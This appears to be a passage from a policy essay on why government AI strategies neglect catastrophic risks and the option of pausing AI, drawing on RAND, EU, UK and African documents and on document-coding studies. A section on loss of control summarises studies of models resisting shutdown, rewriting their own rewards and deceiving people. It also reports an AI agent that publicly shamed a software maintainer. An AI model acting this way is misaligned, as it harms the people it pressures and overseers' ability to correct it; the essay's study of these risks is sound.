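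The European report largely omits that possibility. Its questions about sovereignty are which uses of AI need full European control, which can tolerate controlled dependence on foreign suppliers, and which can rely on ordinary purchasing. All three options involve using AI, so they leave out cases such as a court that would do better without it. Critics of inevitability language predict this kind of omission. Negele and colleagues do note that governments might deliberately slow automation to protect jobs or tax revenue, but they don't develop the idea.

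They are more open to a pause than the small-country argument would suggest. They ask whether Europe should advocate a global pause beyond defined risk thresholds. They also ask whether it could develop verification hardware, which a country can build without a frontier laboratory, so that the United States and China could check an agreement despite their distrust.

### Expectation as a reason to study danger

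The strongest argument for planning on AI's arrival is that people prepare for what they expect. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. They say leaders had foreseen such shocks but failed to plan for the hardest versions, and they want the government to avoid repeating that mistake with AI.

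RAND has followed the same advice. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* describes an initiative that RAND launched in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. The paper acknowledges that the timing is uncertain. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games that model severe economic disruption from advanced AI. Participants had to decide what a country would need in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". Hendrycks and colleagues, who also expect AI to keep advancing, discuss loss of control at length.

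These cases are evidence against the idea that expecting AI to arrive hides its worst dangers. They are weaker evidence that the expectation caused the research. RAND's staff may have started work on AGI because they already feared it, and RAND is not a government.

Europe is a less encouraging example, because expecting human-level AI within a year was evidently not enough to make governments there study it thoroughly. In 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it "already next year". Yet Negele and colleagues found that the EU's AI Office had a relatively limited budget and that Germany took no part in key international forums on AI safety. Two non-profits initiated their study and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic money.

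Negele and colleagues also argue that it is safer to prepare too early than too late. Preparing for fast progress builds skills that remain useful if progress slows, while a Europe that prepared only for slow progress would be "dangerously exposed" to anything faster. This argument is convincing for analysts and emergency plans, but less so for data centres, on which they admit Europe could waste hundreds of billions of euros. The same reasoning supports studying a pause. A government that studied one would lose a few salaries if a pause proved impossible, whereas a government without a plan could lose far more if a pause proved possible and urgent.

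Some defenders also think preparation can protect against bad restrictions. The Institute for Progress, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, recommends preparing for AI systems that do AI research. Its reasons include the direct risks and the chance that disruption will provoke a backlash that leads to "poorly-reasoned policy measures, such as broad bans on new data centers". A government that shares this worry could prepare thoroughly for AI's dangers and still have little interest in studying whether a well-designed halt would work.

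### RAND's middle course

Several RAND papers offer plans for powerful AI while leaving open how, and even whether, it should arrive. The earliest, Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), stays closest to the usual assumption. They say the United States is on the cusp of an AI revolution, though it may take longer than enthusiasts claim. They criticize existing plans for concentrating on the technology and neglecting the wider changes it will bring. After surveying strategy documents, they set out six archetypal strategies and end with "no-regret" steps, which make sense whichever strategy a government prefers.

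In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) questions the value of arriving first. He draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents": in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents will happen whatever the precautions. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more common. He therefore argues that a country should judge its AI policy by net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption.

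A country that adopts AI later could gain more from it overall. Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each gain 10 units a year from AI once they adopt it. One adopts AI immediately but loses 6 units a year to accidents. The other spends two years building safeguards first and then loses only 3 units a year. After five years, the early adopter has a net gain of 20 units and the later one has 21, and the gap grows by 3 units every year after that.

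Jackson's inevitability claim leads him directly to study harm, because he assumes that accidents are coming and asks how to live with them. He also gives governments a competitive reason to wait. But all four of his scenarios assume that advanced AI brings large benefits before costs are subtracted. He concedes that the costs could exceed the benefits, yet he develops a strategy for adopting AI well, at whatever pace, and no similar strategy for declining it.

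RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in 2026, goes further. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it in his newsletter; he is a co-founder of Anthropic. Because nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will unfold, RAND recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its choices open. It sets out seven possible strategies:

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
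|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, deploy AI in phases and get ready to recover from incidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds |
| Deterrence | Halt its own work above set thresholds and stop foreign programmes, by force if necessary |
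| Continuity of Society | Build protected, self-sustaining settlements if all else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and competition to produce safety |

The choice among them depends on five uncertainties, including whether humans can cooperate to restrain AI development. The competition argument assumes they can't. RAND considers the question open and proposes funding work that would be useful if they can, such as technology to verify possible agreements and better information about who has how much computing power. It also wants emergency plans ready. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, so the paper is better evidence of what an adviser can imagine than of what Washington has adopted.

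In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, but they say they are not trying to restrict the pace of AI.

Keeping options open also has a drawback, because a halt probably becomes harder every year if chips and the skills to build advanced models spread. A government could fund verification tools for a decade and then find it had waited too long to use them.

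### Stopping AI alone or together

The main reply to the competition argument is that it applies only to countries acting alone. Countries that cannot stop AI separately might still stop it by agreement, as fishing countries can preserve a shared fish stock with quotas.

Advocates of preparation already accept that countries can do more together than alone to secure access to AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China individually, but that collectively they can keep meaningful control over their technology. If so, it is at least worth studying whether they could also restrain AI development together. They would still need the United States and China to take part, because an agreement without either would achieve much less.

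Detailed proposals for joint restraint exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, though people could keep using current, safe AI. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This scenario also involves threats, since states enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction".

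Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that armed forces will still want dangerous capabilities and that nobody can yet check compliance well enough. These are serious objections to signing a treaty now, but they don't justify leaving the subject unstudied, and the lack of verification tools is a reason to fund research on them. Shared danger may also make cooperation more attractive to states. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding common risks to a model of the race can create conditions for cooperation.

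People who want the United States to stay ahead can also support this research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents the Institute for Progress's proposals, recommends extending the American lead over China, developing verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties", and making future cooperation easier. So some of the people most committed to competition reject the last step of the competition argument and want governments to study how to live with AI and how to limit it at the same time.

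The draft agreement and the 2040 scenario both come from private groups. Judging whether such a deal could hold would require secret intelligence on foreign AI programmes, which these groups presumably lack, so governments may be the only bodies that can do this part of the work.

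## The case that other causes explain the missing risks

A government can neglect a danger without believing that AI is inevitable. It may have too few analysts or have covered the danger in another document. Its officials may doubt that the danger exists, or may not know which office should deal with it. If causes like these explain most of the gaps, rewording national strategies would do little to fill them.

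### Too little money and too few people

In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, an essay on African governments' AI policies, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) present the argument from scarcity before answering it. The argument is that a government with urgent shortages in health, education and infrastructure has good reason to leave uncertain and distant risks for later. On this view, AI safety is a luxury good that a country pursues only after meeting its basic needs. They quote the businessman Tony Elumelu, who said Africa "should not even talk about AI" while it lacks common access to electricity.

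Iluobe and Selvan answer that the most important AI risks for African countries are immediate. Disinformation, misused surveillance and job losses are already there, and dependence on foreign technology is growing. They also deny that safety must come at the expense of development. Governments see such a trade-off partly because public debate about AI is so optimistic and large technology firms influence which issues reach the agenda.

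The point about present harms is fair, but it gives little reason to study the subjects that critics say are missing. An official with two analysts could accept it completely and assign both to disinformation. The point about politics weakens the argument more, because a shortage of staff cannot explain which risks a government picks.

A poor country might also leave catastrophic risks to richer ones. Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine-learning and large language models, so its governments could do little by themselves to prevent a loss of control over AI. But Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African conditions. They warn that countries missing from the discussion may get rules that ignore their priorities.

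A lack of resources doesn't explain the gaps in rich countries well. Germany, for example, could surely have afforded to join the key AI safety forums it stayed out of.

Iluobe and Selvan themselves write that AI "is arriving regardless", through national strategies, foreign investment and the spread of general-purpose tools. They assume AI is inevitable, at least for Africa, and still want governments to study more risks. So the assumption doesn't have to narrow which risks get studied, although Iluobe and Selvan are essayists and face none of the pressures that a ministry does.

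### Risks covered in other documents

Most national AI strategies exist to promote AI, so a strategy may leave out catastrophe only because the government covers it elsewhere. Britain has several such places, including the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026*, the 223-page public version of the government's own assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* complements the register by covering 26 medium- and long-term risks, with about four pages on the effects of AI in its technology chapter.

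In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk. A week later Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that many experts take loss of control seriously and that the government's AI Security Institute was researching it.

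By October the government had gone further. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering changes to a cyber-security bill to help operators of essential services better understand "loss of control risks" and protect against them. A researcher who read only Britain's AI strategy would have missed all of this.

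American documents also differ according to who writes them. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) labelled passages by theme in 25 texts from government, technical organisations and the press, then compared how often each theme appeared. Securitisation means coming to treat an issue as a matter of security. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20% of the labels and militarisation for under 2%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the President and Congress, regulation accounted for about 3% and militarisation for 11%. The two texts appeared four years apart under different presidents, so the type of office is not the only possible reason for the contrast.

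National AI strategies may omit catastrophic risks because other documents, such as risk registers, cover them. This is a weaker explanation for why the strategies omit choices about whether to develop or use AI. A risk register is not an obvious place for a plan to pause AI development, or for a comparison between courts that use AI and courts that don't.

The explanation can also become impossible to test, because anyone can claim that the missing analysis is in a secret file and nobody outside government can check.

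### Risks that no office owns

Officials find it easier to deal with a danger that resembles one they already regulate. Iluobe and Selvan point out that disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy fit familiar rules, have identifiable victims and create political pressure at home. Slower dangers, such as the concentration of power or systems that pursue goals of their own, are more diffuse and harder to turn into policy, so even a government that recognises them may not know what to do.

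Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells likewise find that existing regulatory tools make it easier for governments to take up new concerns. Biden's order required developers of very large models to report how they trained and tested them. Regulators of medicines and aircraft make similar demands, so the order didn't require a new kind of politics. But the researchers think the public would probably have to see AI as a security threat before the government could register, monitor and control every AI model above some level of capability. A pause would presumably face the same difficulty.

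Britain's cyber bill shows how an unfamiliar risk can be handled under legislation designed for other risks. In a statement, Narayan asks how organisations could identify and report near misses, an established idea in safety regulation. But the bill protects services such as health, energy and drinking water, so it might not cover a model that escaped control inside a developer's own laboratory.

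Governments can also create a risk category when they want one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess. The lack of a category may therefore delay attention more than prevent it.

It also does not justify ignoring non-adoption. Ministries often decide not to buy things, and they have procedures for comparing a purchase with doing without it.

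### Doubt about loss of control

Officials may also leave out a risk because they don't believe in it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tested how well supported such doubt is for loss of control, which they define as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They focus on systems that seek power and resist correction.

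From earlier work on how this could happen, they took eight properties that would make it more likely. A dangerous system might:

- act autonomously
- copy itself to other computers
- pursue a goal its developers did not intend
- persuade people
- exploit flaws in the rewards used to train it
- resist being shut down
- understand its own situation
- deceive people strategically

They then selected 19 experimental studies from searches up to August 2025. Three of the six authors independently scored each study for each property it covered. They asked whether the study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and the majority decided.

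The team rated a study's evidence as speculative if any of its scores was "insufficient". Otherwise, they rated the property "weakly plausible" if most of the scores were cautionary and "highly plausible" if most were reasonable. If the study's findings went against the property, they used "weakly implausible" or "highly implausible" instead. The team then combined the studies on each property.

The review rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. It rated self-copying speculative because the two studies of it had conflicting results. It rated situational awareness weakly implausible, and the best-designed study in the review found evidence against it. No study scored "reasonable" on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

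The artificial set-ups account for much of this. Lynch and colleagues told 16 models that they faced shutdown, in a scenario where a model could protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Denison and colleagues trained models on tasks that offered more and more scope for cheating. Some models then rewrote their own rewards without being trained to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not get rid of it.

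The grades depend on how strict the scorers are. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter scorers would have rated six of the properties speculative and only strategic deception weakly plausible. More generous scorers would have rated deception and autonomy highly plausible.

The grade "weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk, though a sceptical minister might read it as "unlikely". Uuk and colleagues say the weak evidence is a reason to pay for better tests, because a loss of control could be irreversible. They add that strong evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties. A responsible researcher would not, for example, release a model onto the internet to see how far it could spread. An official who insists on that kind of proof may not get it until a disaster has happened.

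All three scorers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Any bias from those ties should have raised the grades. The scorers also chose studies partly for how influential they were, which favours striking positive results. So for the models covered, their verdict was probably not too harsh. But those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

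Other researchers think the experiments are weaker still. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to show that apes could learn language. They say many claims about scheming rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions. They do not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely, in future models.

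Later incidents are evidence against the doubters' view. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases outside the laboratory by collecting posts on X that included screenshots or shared chats. They used language models to filter about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and found 698 separate incidents in which an AI system appeared to act against its user's wishes, hide something, or both. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold.

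In the most serious case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When the volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which included nothing of the kind.

This evidence avoids a weakness of the experiments because nobody staged the situations. But the screenshots could be fake or misleading, a language model did the scoring, and 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest qualifying score. None was catastrophic. Some of the increase may also reflect growth in the number of people using AI agents.

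Doubt about loss of control is a plausible reason for older strategies to leave it out. All the studies that Uuk and colleagues scored date from 2024 or 2025, so people drafting strategies in 2019 had theory but few experiments to go on. Doubt is a weaker reason today, and it never explained why strategies leave out the option of not adopting AI, because people can ask whether a school would be better off without a chatbot without believing in rogue AI.

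### Do warnings of catastrophe assume inevitability too?

Some critics agree that talk of inevitability narrows attention, but they blame the people who warn of catastrophe. *AI Going Rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Jascha Bareis, who also co-wrote the 2021 comparison of four countries' strategies, has now found much the same assumption of inevitability in official promises and academic warnings.

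Almost none of the 81 papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. They treat AI as an autonomous agent whose growing abilities are "just depicted as a given". Thorstad's paper is an exception, arguing that physical limits and falling research productivity could slow progress. Bareis and colleagues also object to precise-looking probabilities, which they say make speculation sound like expertise and imply that someone must act at once.

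They argue that attention is limited, so time spent on one future leaves less for other futures and present problems. The neglected problems they mention include the market power of large technology firms and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a similar complaint from a *Nature* editorial: "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

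Some of these warnings do treat AI as inevitable. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause, which Bareis and colleagues cite in their introduction, does not, because asking laboratories to stop assumes that they can. The review also searched only two databases of peer-reviewed work, in September 2024. Much of the experimental research on loss of control appears as preprints and company reports, and many of the studies that Uuk and colleagues scored came out after that search.

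Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, participants remained aware of present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings. But governments might still face a trade-off that the public does not, because a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than one analyst can study both full-time.

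Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give some support to the worry about governments. They argue that presenting AI as a threat from an enemy can move resources towards particular strategic interests and away from other priorities, and can speed up the race. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not say that stories of catastrophe treat AI as inevitable, and they both work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which supported their study.

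States first gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and negotiated a ban afterwards. Alarm about a technology can therefore lead governments to study restraint, provided they fear the technology more than they fear each other.

The claim that catastrophe dominated official attention is also hard to reconcile with the original complaint that national strategies leave it out. Both could be true only if officials expressed their alarm in speeches, summits and bills but not in the strategies.

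### Telling the explanations apart

Several causes can operate in one government. A ministry that expects AI to arrive anyway may assign its few analysts to adoption, in which case both the shortage of analysts and the assumption of inevitability have shaped what it studies. Researchers can separate these causes by looking for cases in which one changes and the others stay the same.

In Britain in October 2026, Narayan's statement gave loss of control new attention, although it still compared AI to the steam engine and promised to keep the country at the forefront. This suggests promotional language need not block work on a frightening risk. But the statement also fits the critics' narrower prediction, because it proposes ways to manage dangerous systems and does not mention pausing their development.

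| Possible cause | What should happen if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Inevitability assumption | When a government drops the language and its resources stay the same, it pays more attention to pausing |
| Scarce resources | Governments study more of the missing subjects as their budgets and staff grow, whatever their strategies say |
| Other documents | Risks missing from a strategy appear in detail in the same government's risk assessments or security papers |
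| No ready category | Attention rises once a law or regulator covers the risk, even without new evidence |
| Doubt | Attention rises after better experiments or serious incidents, even if the inevitability language remains |
| Catastrophe stories | As an office does more work on catastrophe, it does less on present harms |

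## Which risks government documents cover

American federal documents on AI mention attacks on AI systems almost nine times as often as they mention AI that pursues its own goals. Researchers produce such counts by scoring many official texts for the risks they mention. The counts show gaps in these texts more reliably than a close reading of a few strategies, but they don't measure what research governments fund.

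### The American counts

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses 684 federal documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each document's last major step, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The collection includes enacted laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, so it is much broader than America's AI strategies.

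Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, scored every document on each of 24 risks. A document got 1 if it did not mention the risk, and 2 if it discussed the risk in no more than a few sentences without specific measures. To get 3, it had to address the risk itself and set out explicit measures with clear procedures, usually in at least a paragraph. For example, a passage setting up a new oversight board did not count as covering the danger that oversight might fail.

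Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those mentioning documents that scored 3.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that treat it in detail | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 32.5% |
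| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Risks from interacting AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |

Loss of control has no heading of its own. The closest is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and ten documents, or 1.5% of the collection, cover it in detail. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with loss of control because it covers abilities that could help cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons development and self-copying, whether a person misuses them or the system itself goes wrong. Between 123 and 161 of the federal AI documents in the collection (18% to 24%) mention at least one of the two headings. The figure is a range because a document can count under both. Loss of control therefore looks almost totally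 neglected if the broader heading is left out.

Federal documents neglect the risk of AI pursuing its own goals mostly by not mentioning it. When they do mention it, they discuss it in detail 26% of the time, about as often as they do privacy and slightly more often than system security. That figure is based on only 38 documents, so rescoring four of them would change it by more than ten percentage points.

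Competitive dynamics is the risk that a race between companies or states will lead them to release unsafe systems. Many documents mention it, but few discuss it in detail. American officials often cite rivalry with China as a reason to move faster, and a language model could mistake these passages for warnings about racing. If that happened often, fewer than 251 documents really warn about it.

The critics predict that officials neglect dangers whose obvious remedy is to stop AI. System security ranks at the top of the table and AI's own goals rank near the bottom, which fits that prediction. Environmental harm doesn't fit, because a government could reduce it without stopping AI, yet it has the same breadth as AI's own goals and much less depth. Only 36 documents mention AI making jobs worse or increasing inequality, and only 21 mention the concentration of power. Something other than reluctance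 to consider stopping must explain why at least these risks get so little coverage.

The list of 24 risks contains only harms. It has no heading for pausing AI development or for declining to adopt AI, so the American counts can test only one of the three suspected omissions.

### How far to trust the scores

The model's makers and users have tested it only lightly on this task. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which five language models and six human reviewers scored the same six documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best. A trial that small gives little evidence of how well the model handles rare risks. A random sample of six documents from Hung and colleagues' collection would have only about a 30% chance of including at least one that mentions AI pursuing its own goals.

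A model that makes few mistakes overall can still badly distort the count of a rare risk. If it found every document about AI pursuing its own goals but also wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, about 13 of the 38 documents it flagged would be mistakes.

The count for "governance failure" is probably unreliable. Hung and colleagues report 267 documents under that heading and 107 detailed treatments, more than for any other risk. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses the same scoring system, warned that the model's scores for this risk were not reliable enough to show that governments cover it widely. The count for weapons and mass harm is also uncertain, because an appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper pairs the label for weapons with the definition of fraud, and vice versa. The figure for weapons could therefore be 112 documents or 160.

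Low breadth also reflects the kinds of documents in the archive. One is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a hydrology research fellowship and lists AI as a possible topic. Another is an act to train government buyers in AI. Nobody would expect either to discuss loss of control, yet each counts as much as a major executive order, and a bill that never passed counts as much as a law. The number of broad, important documents that leave a risk out would be a more useful measure of what governments neglect.

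AGORA also omits most general laws, even when they apply to AI. A law against making nerve agents covers someone who makes them with a chatbot's help, but it would not be in the archive unless it dealt with AI directly. Secret national-security documents are missing too.

Hung and colleagues compared their counts with a survey of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable each sector of the economy was to each risk. They converted the ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, the experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which is close to 1 on the new scale, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the gap is about 0.8. Finance and health care had the largest gaps once the researchers included depth.

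Federal documents go into most detail about the government's own work. At least 68% of the documents that mention national security set out specific measures for it, and the same is true of public administration. The share is below 45% for every other sector. This is compatible with the critics' view that governments write mainly about how to use AI, but it may only show that federal agencies find it easiest to direct their own work.

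The same experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trends, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. If they are right, most of the headings concern potential catastrophes, so counting only one or two of them will understate how much attention governments give to catastrophe.

### Countries outside the United States

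Simon Mylius led a larger version of the American mapping, which covered more than 1,000 documents by March 2026. It includes texts from around the world, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that most are American. Hung and colleagues' 684 federal documents alone would make up around two thirds of a collection that size. As in the American mapping, AI system security is among the best-covered risks, and environmental harm and the concentration of power are among the worst covered. Because the two collections overlap so heavily, this agreement is almost no evidence about other countries.

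Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) provide far better evidence on other countries in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from 20 jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They found 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, and extracted 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

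They then recorded which risks the provisions on risk assessment named. A provision could name several.

| Risk named | Provisions on risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Risks that cut across categories | 29 |
| Harm to fundamental rights | 21 |
| Cyber risks | 21 |
| Manipulation and harm to democracy | 15 |
| Loss of control | 11 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 11 |
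| Concentration of power | 5 |

Cyber risks are covered about twice as often as loss of control, a much smaller gap than the American one. However, the two studies count different things, and Schwab and colleagues' figures for loss of control and weapons are probably higher because their sample included any document with a provision on either, a rule they applied to no other risk.

Coverage of these two risks is also concentrated in a few places. Five of the 11 provisions on loss of control require an assessment before release, and all five are in EU documents. In another four, a public authority does the assessment. Outside the EU, British documents cover the widest range of risks, but only in documents that recommend action and in provisions for the state's own monitoring. South Korea has its own binding assessment duties, but its AI law mentions neither loss of control nor weapons.

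Government documents seldom turn a general concern about control into a specific test. Of 136 provisions on testing, only four call for tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Three of these come from a single framework in New South Wales, Australia, whose questions for officials include whether a system can be shut down without resisting, and the fourth is in India's guidelines. Only two provisions call for measuring how much a model adds to what a user could already do, although this is the obvious thing to measure when assessing weapons risks.

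Prohibitions are more common, but they rarely concern the worst outcomes. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions. Of these, 24 forbid a capability, and the rest forbid a use or a result. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. Some governments may have covered these subjects in defence documents, which the researchers left out.

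Schwab and colleagues recorded a gap only after a researcher had searched the official sources with a fixed list of terms and an outside expert had checked the results. Their finding that South Africa has nothing in any of the four areas is therefore unlikely to be an oversight. The country withdrew the only document that might have counted, a draft national AI policy, in April 2026.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a smaller exercise, also found thin coverage. It scored 21 policies and other governance documents on 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only about 12 of the 609 scores (2%) were 3s, almost all of them for two EU laws. The scores are one person's judgement, so they add only a little to the larger studies.

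### Tone and safety in African strategies

Iluobe and Selvan came closest to testing whether a document's language is related to its attention to risk, because they rated both in the same texts. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements issued from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read national strategies. They give the number of countries as 12 in one place and 13 in another, and their table lists 13 countries and the African Union.

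The researchers read each strategy in full. They had considered using a computer to sort the texts by topic, but decided that the texts were too few and too varied. They called a strategy's tone enthusiastic if it presented AI as an opportunity, instrumental if it presented AI as a development tool that needs managing, and cautious if it presented AI as a field requiring restraint. They also rated how much each strategy emphasised development and safety, and how specific it was about institutions and enforcement.

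Sorting their 14 strategies by tone and safety gives this table:

| Tone | Low safety attention | Medium | Medium-high | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Instrumental | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Safety gets little attention in three of the four enthusiastic strategies (Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Senegal), three of the eight instrumental ones and neither of the cautious ones. Among the enthusiastic strategies, only Ghana's gives safety much attention. The pattern is similar in public statements. Three of the four governments whose statements were plainly enthusiastic gave safety little attention in them, compared with none of the three whose statements were plainly instrumental.

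This pattern is consistent with the critics' view, but 14 documents are too few to rule out chance. Randomly assigning the six "low" ratings among the 14 strategies would give at least three to the four enthusiastic ones about 17% of the time. Changing a single country's rating could also weaken the pattern. If Senegal's strategy had earned a medium for safety, only half of the enthusiastic strategies would be rated low.

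How the ratings were made matters more than the numbers, because the same readers judged both tone and safety and reported no check on whether a second reader would have agreed. A reader who has just read a long chapter on safety is likely to find the whole document more cautious. The definitions add to this effect. They class a strategy as cautious if it treats AI as needing restraint, which it can hardly do without discussing risks. Some of the link between tone and safety therefore comes from the rating scheme itself.

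A strategy's tone also doesn't show whether a government considers AI inevitable, since a government can be enthusiastic about AI and regard it as a choice, or dread AI and think nobody can stop it. The safety rating doesn't measure attention to catastrophe either. Iluobe and Selvan found that the strategies' safety passages were overwhelmingly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Nigeria's strategy earned a high rating partly for its formal system of risk categories, and Kenya's discusses the power of technology platforms. They found little sustained discussion of increasingly capable AI systems and their risks in any of the documents.

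All 14 strategies strongly emphasize development. That emphasis may well reduce attention to safety in all of them, but it cannot explain why Morocco's strategy covers safety so much better than Benin's, because both strategies share it.

How much attention a government appears to pay to safety also depends on which documents are studied. Nine countries and the African Union appear in both of the study's tables. In four cases (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda), the strategy pays more attention to safety than the public statements do, and only South Africa's strategy pays less. Ethiopia, for example, drops from medium-high in its strategy to low in its statements. A researcher who read only the statements would probably underestimate how much attention these four governments pay to safety.

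### The missing term "AGI"

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou et al., 2025) looked for artificial general intelligence in official documents from 11 countries and the European Union, and found it in none of them. The countries include the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia, so the result seems like strong evidence of neglect.

The finding about AGI is weaker than it sounds because of the documents in the sample. The US documents are two memoranda from April 2025 on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. The Chinese documents include rules on AI in weather services, and the Indian ones include the Information Technology Act of 2000. Few people would expect any of these to cover AGI. The sample also includes some national strategies, but India's dates from 2018 and Norway's from 2020.

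The British sample consisted of the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill in the House of Lords. It omitted the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which the government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Including that strategy would have changed the result, though a single mention of the risk is shallow coverage.

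Searching for a term can also miss a risk that officials describe in other words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the British government's statement of October 2026 both cover loss of control, one of the main dangers people associate with AGI. A search of such texts for "AGI" could still find nothing.

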